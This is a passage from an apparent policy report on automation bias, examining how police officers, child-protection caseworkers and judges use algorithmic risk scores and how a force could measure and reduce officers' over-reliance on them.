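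This danger differs from the one in the Hemid case. A low rating may lead an officer to stop looking too early, while a flag sends an officer to look for something wrong, which risks confirmation bias. A driver's nervousness or an unusual route home may seem to support a suspicion that the software created. These are press reports about particular stops, with no count of how many flagged drivers the police ignored or quickly let go. They also concern travel patterns, not a score for a person's risk of offending, so they offer little evidence of how a custody officer would use HART.

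### Why the Spanish and Durham figures differ

Most of the gap between 95% and 55.5% could arise even if Spanish and English officers had the same attitude to their algorithms, though it is often taken to mean that only the Spanish officers defer. The Spanish officers saw the software's level and then said whether they agreed, while the Durham officers made a separate forecast. People who work independently on a three-level scale will often disagree, and nobody knows how often Spanish officers would choose VioGén's level if they had to decide before seeing it.

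Spanish officers also supply the information that VioGén uses. An officer who has just recorded threats, jealousy and a weapon will usually expect a high rating and see no reason to change it. HART used only the force's records, so a custody officer who had met the suspect that evening had different evidence and was more likely to disagree with the score.

The rules affect which disagreements appear in the figures. From 2020 at the latest, Spanish officers could record that a rating was too low but not that it was too high. Durham officers could depart from HART in either direction, and did not have to justify doing so because they did not know that they disagreed with it.

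Heavy workloads also push officers toward accepting the software's risk level. About 20 new cases of gender violence reach the police in Seville every day, according to Francisco Javier Curto, a commander there. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Officers can keep the software's level with a click but must give a reason to change it, and raising it may commit colleagues to patrols they have no time for.

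In Spain, the risk level largely determines what the police must do. Under the rules described in the 2018 book, a woman rated "not appreciated" received much the same help as anyone else who reports a crime. "Low" brought a 24-hour contact number and occasional calls, "medium" brought occasional patrols near her home and workplace, and "high" brought frequent patrols and pressure to move to a shelter. Each step up took officers away from other victims. A Durham officer who wrote "high" instead of "moderate" before seeing HART's forecast created no such duties, so had much less reason to settle for a level someone else had chosen.

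## Evidence from courts and child protection

Studies of how child protection workers and judges use risk scores have stronger designs than any study of how police use them. One team used a software fault that displayed wrong scores, another transcribed staff discussing real cases, and a third compared judges assigned similar defendants. These officials seldom followed a score blindly. But most of the judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, so frequent overrides are not a sign of good judgement.

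### A fault that displayed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on records of welfare contact, criminal justice, behavioural health and public benefits. One model estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home, and another estimates the risk of a further report. Staff see the highest score for any child in the case. If a removal score reaches 18, the tool flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

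The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score workers saw with the one they should have seen. Workers could still open the correct records, and they knew what the caller had reported. If they had relied only on the score, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct.

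Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, child protection workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

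The result is harder to interpret because the fault did not affect families at random. It could only hide the history of families who had one, and the calls about them may also have been more alarming. Workers may have responded to the call without noticing anything odd about the score. Still, they used information outside the displayed score and acted on it even when the score was low. This is the best field evidence that officials can avoid omission errors.

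The same researchers found a less reassuring pattern in a later paper (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which compared cases with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the fault wrongly flagged a case, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as in similar cases without a flag, and the investigation was less likely to lead to services. This suggests commission errors, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged cases, and the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

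Besides marking a case as high risk, the flag required workers to ask a supervisor before closing it, which takes time and draws attention to the decision. Some workers may have doubted the score but investigated anyway because that was easier. They still closed about a third of all flagged cases without an investigation.

The workers' use of other information also reduced the racial gap in investigations from 15 percentage points to 9. If the tool alone had selected the same number of cases, it would have chosen 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. The workers investigated 62% and 53%, respectively.

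### What caseworkers said about scores

Eiermann and colleagues observed the reasoning directly by transcribing 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. A team first reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed whether to investigate. In randomly chosen meetings, it then looked at a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. The average case took about 12 minutes.

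When a score matched their decision, teams accepted it with remarks such as "makes sense", and the researchers never saw them question it. Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it.

When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually explained why the tool was wrong. Many of their reasons were good. The tool used 460 predictors but nothing from the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury, a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Caseworkers also knew which relatives the child was staying with and whether the family already had a social worker. But some of their explanations relied on the false assumption that parents' criminal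 records affected the score. A person who believes this may dismiss a high score as the product of old convictions.

The teams looked for flaws only in scores they disagreed with, which is a clear example of confirmation bias. Their decisions may still have been good, because they had discussed each case before seeing the score and often had relevant facts that the tool lacked.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team first thought a child's unexplained cuts were too uncertain to investigate, but a score of 16 led it to reconsider. In the other, a score of 20 prompted staff to contact colleagues who were already investigating the family.

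Across the meetings, the researchers found no significant relation between scores and decisions (β = −0.02, SE = 0.04), which they took as further evidence that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The estimate is imprecise, and a score ten points higher could still have been associated with almost double the odds of an investigation. A true lack of relation would itself be worrying, because teams would have been no more likely to investigate the children at greatest predicted risk of removal. The study did not follow the children, so it cannot show whether the teams or the tool judged better. Other evidence suggests that screening misses many children. According to Grimon and Mills's *Better Together* (2025), most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

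A randomised trial found that a score can improve decisions without changing most of them. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the rest. Access to the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Part of that fall may have come from moving children out of the homes that people had been reporting. The results cannot show whether supervisors read the other records less carefully once they had a score.

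### Judges who override an algorithm

The best evidence on whether overrides help comes from bail hearings in a large American city. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention. Overall, they overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases.

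Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this problem by using the court's rota, which gave judges similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, so their cases indicated how often defendants in general would miss court or be rearrested. By repeating this estimate for defendants below different risk scores, the researchers could work out how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge:

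effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

"Misconduct" here means a missed court date or a new arrest. A positive result means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. The comparison holds the release rate constant so that a judge does not look like a poor forecaster merely for releasing more people.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although the margin of error is wide and the true share could be about 40%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

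To find out why, the researchers compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The second group probably included some judges who were no better than the algorithm, so its results only roughly describe the best 10%. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information it contained in similar ways. They differed mainly in how they used facts outside the score.

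The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, even though those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

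The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After police arrested someone else for a serious violent crime while that person was awaiting trial, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate did not change detectably.

The groups also chose different conditions for release. The stronger judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, while the weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to require money. This complicates the finding about accuracy. Because supervision or treatment may prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges may have been better at choosing helpful conditions rather than at predicting who would offend. Police also need to be good at choosing measures that will protect a victim.

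Judges who had once been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to belong to the stronger group, which seems to bear directly on police. But this was the only significant result among the eight characteristics the researchers tested. If none of the eight mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result.

### When a score comes with a recommendation

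A recommendation can change decisions even when the forecast stays the same. In Kentucky, judges set bail by telephone in a few minutes, after an official told them about the defendant. Before June 2011, they could already learn whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. That month, a law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

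Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured the effect using about 131,000 cases. The design relied partly on the cut-off between moderate and high risk, where defendants with 13 points received the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their risk was nearly the same. In the scoring table that McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides*, one point could depend on whether the defendant had a verified means of support.

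Before the law, judges allowed release without money bail in 32% of cases. The law increased these decisions by about half for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the cut-off.

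Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. This fits the results, but other explanations are possible. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, and some may have agreed with the legislature that courts were using money bail too often.

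Police risk levels often work like recommendations. In Spain, for example, a "medium" rating is followed by patrols. If a force changed the measures attached to a level, officers might override that level more or less often without changing their view of the risk.

Judges do not follow recommendations equally for everyone. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites an earlier study in which Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges spared young people longer sentences by departing from a sentencing tool, but they also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

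Pruss's interviews show that officials may ignore a tool for reasons unrelated to the case. Since July 2020, Pennsylvania courts have had a sentencing tool that marks low- and high-risk defendants with the words "Additional Information". The label is meant to widen the search for facts by prompting the judge to order a background report. Yet the 15 judges Pruss interviewed overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". Pruss attributes this to local habits about ordering reports, changes that stripped down the tool after public criticism, and poor communication with judges. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but the state sentencing commission also found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

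### A police rating in a Basque court

Since 2009, the regional police in Spain's Basque Country have used their own tool to assess partner violence. An officer completes a 20-item questionnaire and sends the result to court with the case report. The judge uses both to assess the danger.

Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024), in *Judging the algorithm*, describe the case of a woman they call María, who reported her former husband in 2018. The tool rated the risk as low. He had not threatened to kill her, but he was stalking her and her daughter, walking around their home and ringing the entryphone. The tool had no item for this behaviour, but the judge read about it in the report and concluded that the risk was high.

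María's case shows how a second reader can correct a score, whereas in the Castellón case a judge relied partly on a low police rating. But the Basque judge could correct the score only because the police had recorded the stalking. If an officer sees a low score and stops asking questions, the report the judge receives lacks the facts needed to challenge the score.

Judges have good reason to check this tool's ratings, because Valdivia and colleagues found that it classified more than half of severe cases as low risk. Its designers built it from 1,081 reported cases by looking for features that distinguished severe violence from less severe violence, so the error rate measures how well it recognises severe cases rather than how well it predicts future attacks. Judges receive the ratings without clear guidelines on how much weight to give them.

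### What carries over to police

The Allegheny findings apply better to some police tools than to others. Hotline workers there could catch a wrong score because the correct records were in a separate system. A Durham custody officer could likewise check a national database that HART did not use. A Spanish officer may have no such check on a VioGén score, because if the officer never asked a question, both the score and the file are distorted.

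Many Allegheny workers had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. Spain has used VioGén since 2007, so many of its officers have never worked without it. Experience affects how people respond to a score. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a different set of decisions at a child abuse hotline, senior workers were far more likely than junior colleagues to order an investigation at the same score, though that does not show which group was right.

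The Colorado teams had colleagues to argue with and formed a view before they saw the score. Police officers often decide alone, and Eiermann and colleagues note that they must act faster and more spontaneously. The bail judges' situation was closer to a custody officer's, since they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Their poor results are a reason for caution about quick overrides, although the study did not test whether more time would have helped.

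A later hearing may reveal a judge's mistake, but police often act before any hearing. If an officer sends a victim home without protection because of a low score, the victim may be in danger that night. If the officer releases a suspect and takes no further action, the case may never reach a judge who could notice what the officer missed.

Angelova and colleagues' stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates but differed in the information they used. Simply telling officers to override scores more often would therefore be a mistake. An officer who raises a "low" rating because a neighbour has just heard the suspect threaten the victim is using a relevant fact that the score lacks. A killing by an unrelated suspect last week is not a relevant reason to raise it.

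## How to measure shortcuts in a police force

A force that wants to know whether officers use its risk score as a shortcut will probably look first at the acceptance rate, which the software already records. That rate cannot answer the question. Imagine a force where officers write down a first judgement in 1,000 cases, then see the score and make a final decision. The force is invented, though its figures echo those from Durham and Spain. The first judgements match the score in 555 cases, and officers later accept the score in 950. If everyone who already agreed with the score kept to it, the other acceptances came from officers who had disagreed:

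950 − 555 = 395

395 ÷ (1,000 − 555) = 0.89

When officers and the score disagreed, the final decision matched the score 89% of the time. That share would be higher if some officers had first agreed with the score and then decided against it.

In a second force, the first judgements match the score in 950 cases and nobody changes their mind. Its acceptance rate is also 95%, but the score changed no decisions. Without the first judgements, nobody could tell the two forces apart. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about experiments. When a person's first answer already matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on it.

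Officers may have been right to give way to the score even in 89% of disagreements. Suppose that in the 445 disagreements the score was right 240 times, the officer 150 times and neither 55 times. Officers switched to the score in 220 of the 240 cases where it was right, or 92%. But they kept their own judgement in only 20 of the 150 cases where they were right, or 13%. Von Felten and colleagues use these two shares to measure appropriate reliance, and ideally both would be 100%. Officers who accepted every score would get 100% and 0%, so this force comes close to accepting scores blindly.

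### Five measures, from weakest to strongest

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues that work which arrives with a score attached can narrow the questions reviewers ask, but that whether it does so depends on the task, on how far people rely on the score and on who has authority. Each force therefore has to check for itself. It can use five measures, which differ in cost and in what they can prove:

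| Measure | What the force needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of files opened and time spent | Software that records searches | Phone calls, conversations and the weight officers gave each fact |
| First and final judgements | A rating made before the score appears | Which facts officers dropped |
| Policy capturing | Many case files with known facts | Whether officers would have looked for those facts |
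| Planted errors | Test cases with a wrong score and evidence that exposes it | Everyday behaviour, if officers recognise the test |
| Random display of the score | Authority to hide the score in some cases, and a large number of cases | The reason for any change |

### Logs of searches and reasons

A log of which databases officers open costs little to keep, but the force needs to compare similar cases. Officers may open fewer databases after a low score because those cases are simpler. To allow for this, the force can run the algorithm on cases from before its introduction and pick out those that would have scored low. If officers opened the national database in 70% of those older cases and now open it in 45% of low-scoring ones (invented figures), the score may have discouraged them. A new computer system or a staff shortage could have had the same effect, so the force should also check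 whether searches fell in high-scoring cases.

Time spent on a file is harder to interpret than searches. An officer may leave the file on the screen while making tea, or finish quickly because the score was useful.

Written reasons add information that a search log lacks. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. In the invented force, this would explain the 50 overrides but none of the 950 acceptances. The guidance also asks for a log of reviewers' decisions and what they considered, which is more useful here if it includes a sample of acceptances.

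*When “Tough” Cops Divert and “Soft” Cops Charge* (Slothower, 2019) shows how detailed such a record can be. In that study, 34 officers in a large urban force each read up to 20 case descriptions and chose between prosecution and an out-of-court disposal. For each case they listed every fact they thought relevant, which option it favoured, and why. They recorded 2,241 facts in 645 responses, about 3.5 per response. Officers often drew opposite conclusions from the same fact in the same case, which a tick-box list of "factors considered" would have hidden.

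People's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable, as shown by the pilots who remembered cues that did not exist. A force can check some officers' accounts against the search log. If an officer cites a conviction that appears only in the national database but never opened it, the force should ask where the information came from.

### First and final judgements

When officers give their estimates as numbers, the force can calculate how far each one moved towards the score. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

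weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (score − first)

Suppose an officer first puts the risk at 60%, sees a score of 20% and settles on 30%. The weight is

(30 − 60) ÷ (20 − 60) = 0.75

The officer moved three-quarters of the way toward the score, which is a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the score, and 1 means the officer adopted it. For comparison, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, puts the usual weight people give to advice at around 0.3.

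The formula breaks down when the first judgement and the score are close together. If they are equal, it divides by zero. If the officer starts at 22%, sees 20% and ends at 24%, the weight is −1, although the officer has barely moved. Averaging this case with the one above gives −0.125, as if officers moved away from scores. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles the problem in two ways. One is to drop cases with a gap of less than five points and cut off weights below 0 or above 1. The other is to estimate a single weight from all the cases together, so that larger gaps count for more:

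pooled weight = sum of (final − first)(score − first) ÷ sum of (score − first)²

For the two cases, this gives 1,196 ÷ 1,604 = 0.75, which describes the officer's behaviour much better. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) also recommends regression instead of ratios.

An average weight can hide differences between officers. If the average is 0.5, every officer may have moved halfway towards the score, or half may have copied it while the rest ignored it. The second force has a group of officers who need attention, and the first may not. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, found that compromise was the most common response overall, but that people in some studies rejected advice outright more often than they compromised. A force should therefore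 report how many officers ignored, adopted or partly followed the score. It should also compare cases with similar gaps between the officer's initial estimate and the score, because *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that people tend to give less weight to advice that is further from their own estimate.

Asking officers for a first judgement can change what they do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In one experiment, participants made their own prediction first. Those who could see the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the two earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that predicting first helped them notice unusual flats. A force that demands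 a first judgement in every case may therefore reduce the shortcut it is trying to measure. It could instead ask for one in a random tenth of cases and compare the searches and final ratings with those in the rest.

First judgements can also become less independent over time. In von Felten and colleagues' study, 46 people diagnosed made-up patients before and after seeing a computer's advice, and the researchers noticed that repeated exposure to the advice could influence people's first diagnoses. Similarly, an officer who has seen many scores may guess the next one and record it as a first judgement. The weight of advice would then be low, or impossible to calculate, because the officer had already learned to predict the score.

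### Policy capturing

Policy capturing can show which facts lose influence. Waaland and Keeley (1985), in *Police Decision Making in Wife Abuse*, used it with 36 patrol officers in Oregon long before forces had risk algorithms. Each officer read 71 short case files and chose between no action, a reprimand, removing the husband and arresting him. The files varied seven facts, including the victim's injury, earlier assaults, drinking, and how the husband treated the police. Such facts tend to occur together in real cases, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered, so the researchers varied them almost independently. Fifteen files were duplicates included to test whether officers were consistent, and no officer reported noticing them.

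A separate regression for each officer then estimated the weight of each fact. Injury had the most influence on 33 of the 36 officers. Earlier assaults did not influence 15 officers, but accounted for up to 61% of the variation in other officers' decisions. An average for the whole force would have hidden this difference. The task took about an hour, so a force could repeat it.

To study a score, the force would show it with some files and hide it with others, at random. The regression would be

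*R* = *a* + Σ *b*ₖ*F*ₖ + *D* × (*c* + *dS* + Σ *g*ₖ*F*ₖ) + error

*R* is the officer's risk estimate, converted to log odds. Each *F*ₖ is 1 if the file contains fact *k* and 0 otherwise. *S* is the score, also in log odds, and *D* is 1 if the officer can see it and 0 otherwise. *b*ₖ is the weight of fact *k* when the officer cannot see the score, and *d* is the weight of the score. *g*ₖ measures how much the weight of fact *k* changes when the officer can see the score. For a fact outside the score, a negative *g*ₖ is a possible sign of narrowing.

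The score depends on some of the facts in the file, so the regression may not cleanly separate the score's influence from theirs. Researchers can solve this by giving different officers copies of the same file with slightly different scores.

Suppose the files differ in whether the suspect sent a threatening message that morning, and officers' typical estimates are as follows (all invented):

| | No threat | Threat | Threat multiplies the odds by |
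|---|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 10% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Score of 5% shown | 5% | 10% | 2.1 |

The weight of the threat falls from 1.79 to 0.75 in log odds, so *g* is −1.04. Its effect in percentage points falls from 30 to 5, but part of that drop is harmless because the same weight changes a low estimate by fewer percentage points.

Whether the fall from 6.0 to 2.1 in the weight officers give the threat is harmful depends on the threat's likelihood ratio among past cases with the same score. If that ratio is 6 and the algorithm does not use the threat, officers now give it far too little weight. If the ratio is 1 because the threat is already an input, they were right to give it less separate weight but should have given it none. If the ratio is 1.5 because the algorithm records only earlier threats, their adjustment is nearly right.

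The force cannot treat the judgments of officers who did not see the score as correct, because those officers may have given the threat too much weight. Grogger found signs of this for threats to kill in Manchester. If the force has too few past cases to estimate the ratio, it can compare how officers treat two facts in the same files, such as the recorded assaults, which the algorithm uses, and this morning's message, which it does not. Officers who give less separate weight to the assaults but full weight to the message are using the score sensibly. If they discount both, they have probably stopped distinguishing what the score covers from what it leaves out.

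One limit of paper cases is that ordering an arrest involves no paperwork or danger, as Waaland and Keeley point out. Several officers said that facts missing from the files, such as whether children were present, might have changed their decisions. Officers also don't have to look for the facts that are in the files. A better version for studying risk scores would put some facts behind buttons marked "national database" or "call the neighbour" and record which officers pressed them.

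### Test cases with planted errors

A planted-error test gives officers a score that the force knows is wrong, along with evidence that exposes the mistake. Where that evidence appears determines which errors the test can detect. If the database entry that contradicts a "low" score is already on the screen, an officer who accepts the score makes a commission error. If the officer has to open the database to find the entry, the test can also detect omission errors, and a search log will show which kind occurred.

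The ICO suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Forces should use closed or fictional cases, since a false "low" rating in a live case could leave a victim unprotected. Occasionally a real scoring fault allows the same test, as it did for De-Arteaga and colleagues in Allegheny County.

The test must include correct scores as well as wrong ones, because rejecting wrong scores doesn't by itself show that an officer is alert to errors. An officer who rejects 60% of the wrong scores and 50% of the correct ones can hardly tell the two apart, and mostly rejects scores out of a general dislike of them.

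Small tests give very uncertain results. If officers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The force can't tell whether its officers miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them. With 120 catches out of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% after training, a force would need roughly 150 planted errors before and another 150 after. These calculations assume the results are independent. If four officers each judged five of the 20 errors, one careless officer could account for much of the result, and the true uncertainty would be greater.

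Planted errors are also a good way to test changes to the software, because even sensible changes can backfire. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included two flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see how the model worked corrected these prices less than those who could not. The extra detail probably distracted them, since the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out the odd flats.

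### Showing the score at random

The strongest way to measure shortcuts is to randomly choose the real cases in which officers see the score. Cases with and without the score should then be otherwise alike, so any sizeable difference in searches, ratings or decisions comes from the score.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an algorithm's recommendations changed bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm recommended either release without a deposit or cash bail, and judges saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases. Their decisions matched it in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) when they saw it and in 659 of 943 (69.9%) when they did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. The 75.5% figure alone could give the false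 impression that the algorithm decided three-quarters of the cases.

That is a net figure, so some judges could have moved towards the recommendation while others moved away. But it fits the wider evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on such tools in court and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions.

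In these interim results from Wisconsin, the recommendation did not make judges' decisions significantly more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse. In Angelova and colleagues' study, by contrast, the algorithm did better than 90% of the judges. A force therefore cannot assume that another organisation's results will hold for its own officers and score.

The Wisconsin trial also shows that such a test needs many cases. With 1,891 cases, the standard error on the change in agreement was 2 points. With a tenth as many, it would have been about 6 points, too large to detect the change. Random display alone doesn't show why decisions changed, but a force can learn much more by combining it with a search log. For example, if officers open the national database in 65% of cases without a score and 48% with one, and the gap is largest for low scores, the force has direct evidence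 that the score discourages searching.

### Outcomes that the force never sees

To judge whether a score improves decisions, the force must know what would have happened to victims without protection, which it can observe only for those it left unprotected. Babuta and Oswald conclude that the accuracy of a prediction cannot be tested once the police have acted on it. That is true of a single case, but if the force shows officers the score at random, it can compare how many mistakes they make with and without it.

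Take 2,000 invented cases, half with the score hidden and half with it shown:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, new violence | 60 | 50 |
| Unprotected, no new violence | 640 | 670 |
| Protected | 300 | 280 |

The score reduced the number of victims whom police wrongly left unprotected from 60 to 50. Nobody knows how many of the protected victims would have been safe anyway. But because the groups were random, each should contain about the same number of women who would have been safe without protection. Officers who were shown the score left 30 more of these women unprotected, so they must have protected 30 fewer needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this reasoning holds in general.

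This method depends on three conditions. The score must affect violence only through the officer's decision. This condition fails if the officer tells the suspect about a "high" rating and frightens him into stopping. Victims must be equally likely to report new violence in both groups. And the scores an officer sees in some cases must not influence how the officer handles other cases. The Wisconsin researchers used only first arrests to reduce that risk. A police force could assign whole teams to work with or without the score, but it would then need many more cases.

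The method also treats it as correct to protect any victim who would otherwise be attacked, even if protection fails. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a finer division from earlier work. In domestic abuse, a "preventable" case leads to violence only without protection, a "risky" case leads to violence either way, and a "safe" case leads to no violence. Patrols help only in preventable cases. Telling preventable cases from risky ones matters a great deal to a force deciding where to send patrols, but it requires stronger assumptions.

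A force that cannot hide the score has to rely on its records. Angelova and colleagues' method does not suit most forces, because it needs cases to reach officers more or less at random. For Manchester, Grogger's team instead estimated how much protection had changed the risk in each case, and used this to estimate what would have happened without it. This method assumes that the records capture everything that influenced both the officer's decision and the later violence, so the estimates may be wrong if, for example, an officer protected a victim because she looked terrified but did not write that down.

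### Officers who know they are being tested

Officers may search more thoroughly when they think someone is watching. A force can estimate the difference by comparing how often they take the same step in test cases and in similar real ones. If officers open the national database in 90% of test cases but only 55% of similar real ones, the rate at which they catch planted errors probably overstates how often they catch real ones. Telling officers that there will be occasional tests, but not when, is fairer than testing them in secret and makes the test cases harder to spot. If officers check more of their real cases because any case might be a test, the search log will record that too.

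## Countermeasures and legal duties

A force that finds its officers using the score as a shortcut can change the screen, the training, or the rules about who answers for a decision. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on other people, but none of the trials in this table involved police officers using a risk score:

| Countermeasure | What it is meant to prevent | Who took part in trials |
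|---|---|---|
| First judgement before the score | Too little searching, too little weight for other facts | Volunteers, medical specialists |
| Delays and prompts | Accepting a score that visible evidence contradicts | Volunteers, students |
| Practice with failures | Omission or commission errors, depending on the practice | Operators of a simulated plant |
| Accountability | Too little checking | Students, pilots, forecasters |
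| List of facts the score omits | Neglect of those facts, double counting | Volunteers |
| Written reasons for accepting | Acceptance without thought | No direct trial |
| Supervisor's approval | Errors that one person would miss | Students in pairs |

In the closest trial on police, short explanations of a system's advice had no significant effect on Dutch officers' trust. Durham made its custody officers record their own forecasts to compare them with HART's, not to find out whether recording them changed any decisions.

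### A first judgement before the score

An officer who must enter a rating before the score appears has to look at the case first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, which gave its advice either before or after they made their own judgement. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when it came first. Similarly, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of medical imaging, people who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's advice relied less on it when it was wrong.

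In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, asking people to judge a defendant's risk before seeing the score made their estimates only slightly more accurate, but it almost removed the racial gap in the score's influence.

People who have committed to an answer may also resist good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who make their own judgment first use an algorithm's advice less, even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. This would be a loss in domestic abuse cases, where statistical models have predicted later violence better than officers' grades.

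Making a judgement before seeing the score doesn't remove the score's influence. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved on average about halfway from their initial estimates towards the computer's (a weight of advice of 0.51). They did so whether this made them more or less accurate, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

The rule may even encourage officers to count the same evidence twice. If an officer writes "high" and the software then returns "high", the officer may think that two independent opinions agree, although both are based on the same custody record. An officer in a hurry can also satisfy the rule by entering the middle level every time.

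### Delays and prompts

Asking for a first judgement is an example of a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response when someone is making a decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps on 199 American volunteers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

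The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row follows from the other two, because the AI was right in three-quarters of the questions. For the forcing steps, for example:

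(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

The forcing steps reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. People with no AI still did far better on those questions, and the steps seem to have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. A step that raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but a police force should check for such a loss before slowing down every decision with these steps.

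The three steps did not differ significantly, so this trial is no reason to prefer a first judgement to a simple delay. It also provides little evidence about whether people would look for missing information, because the photograph contained everything they needed to catch the mistake. An officer who waits 30 seconds may think harder about the file on the screen but still not open the database that holds the missing entries.

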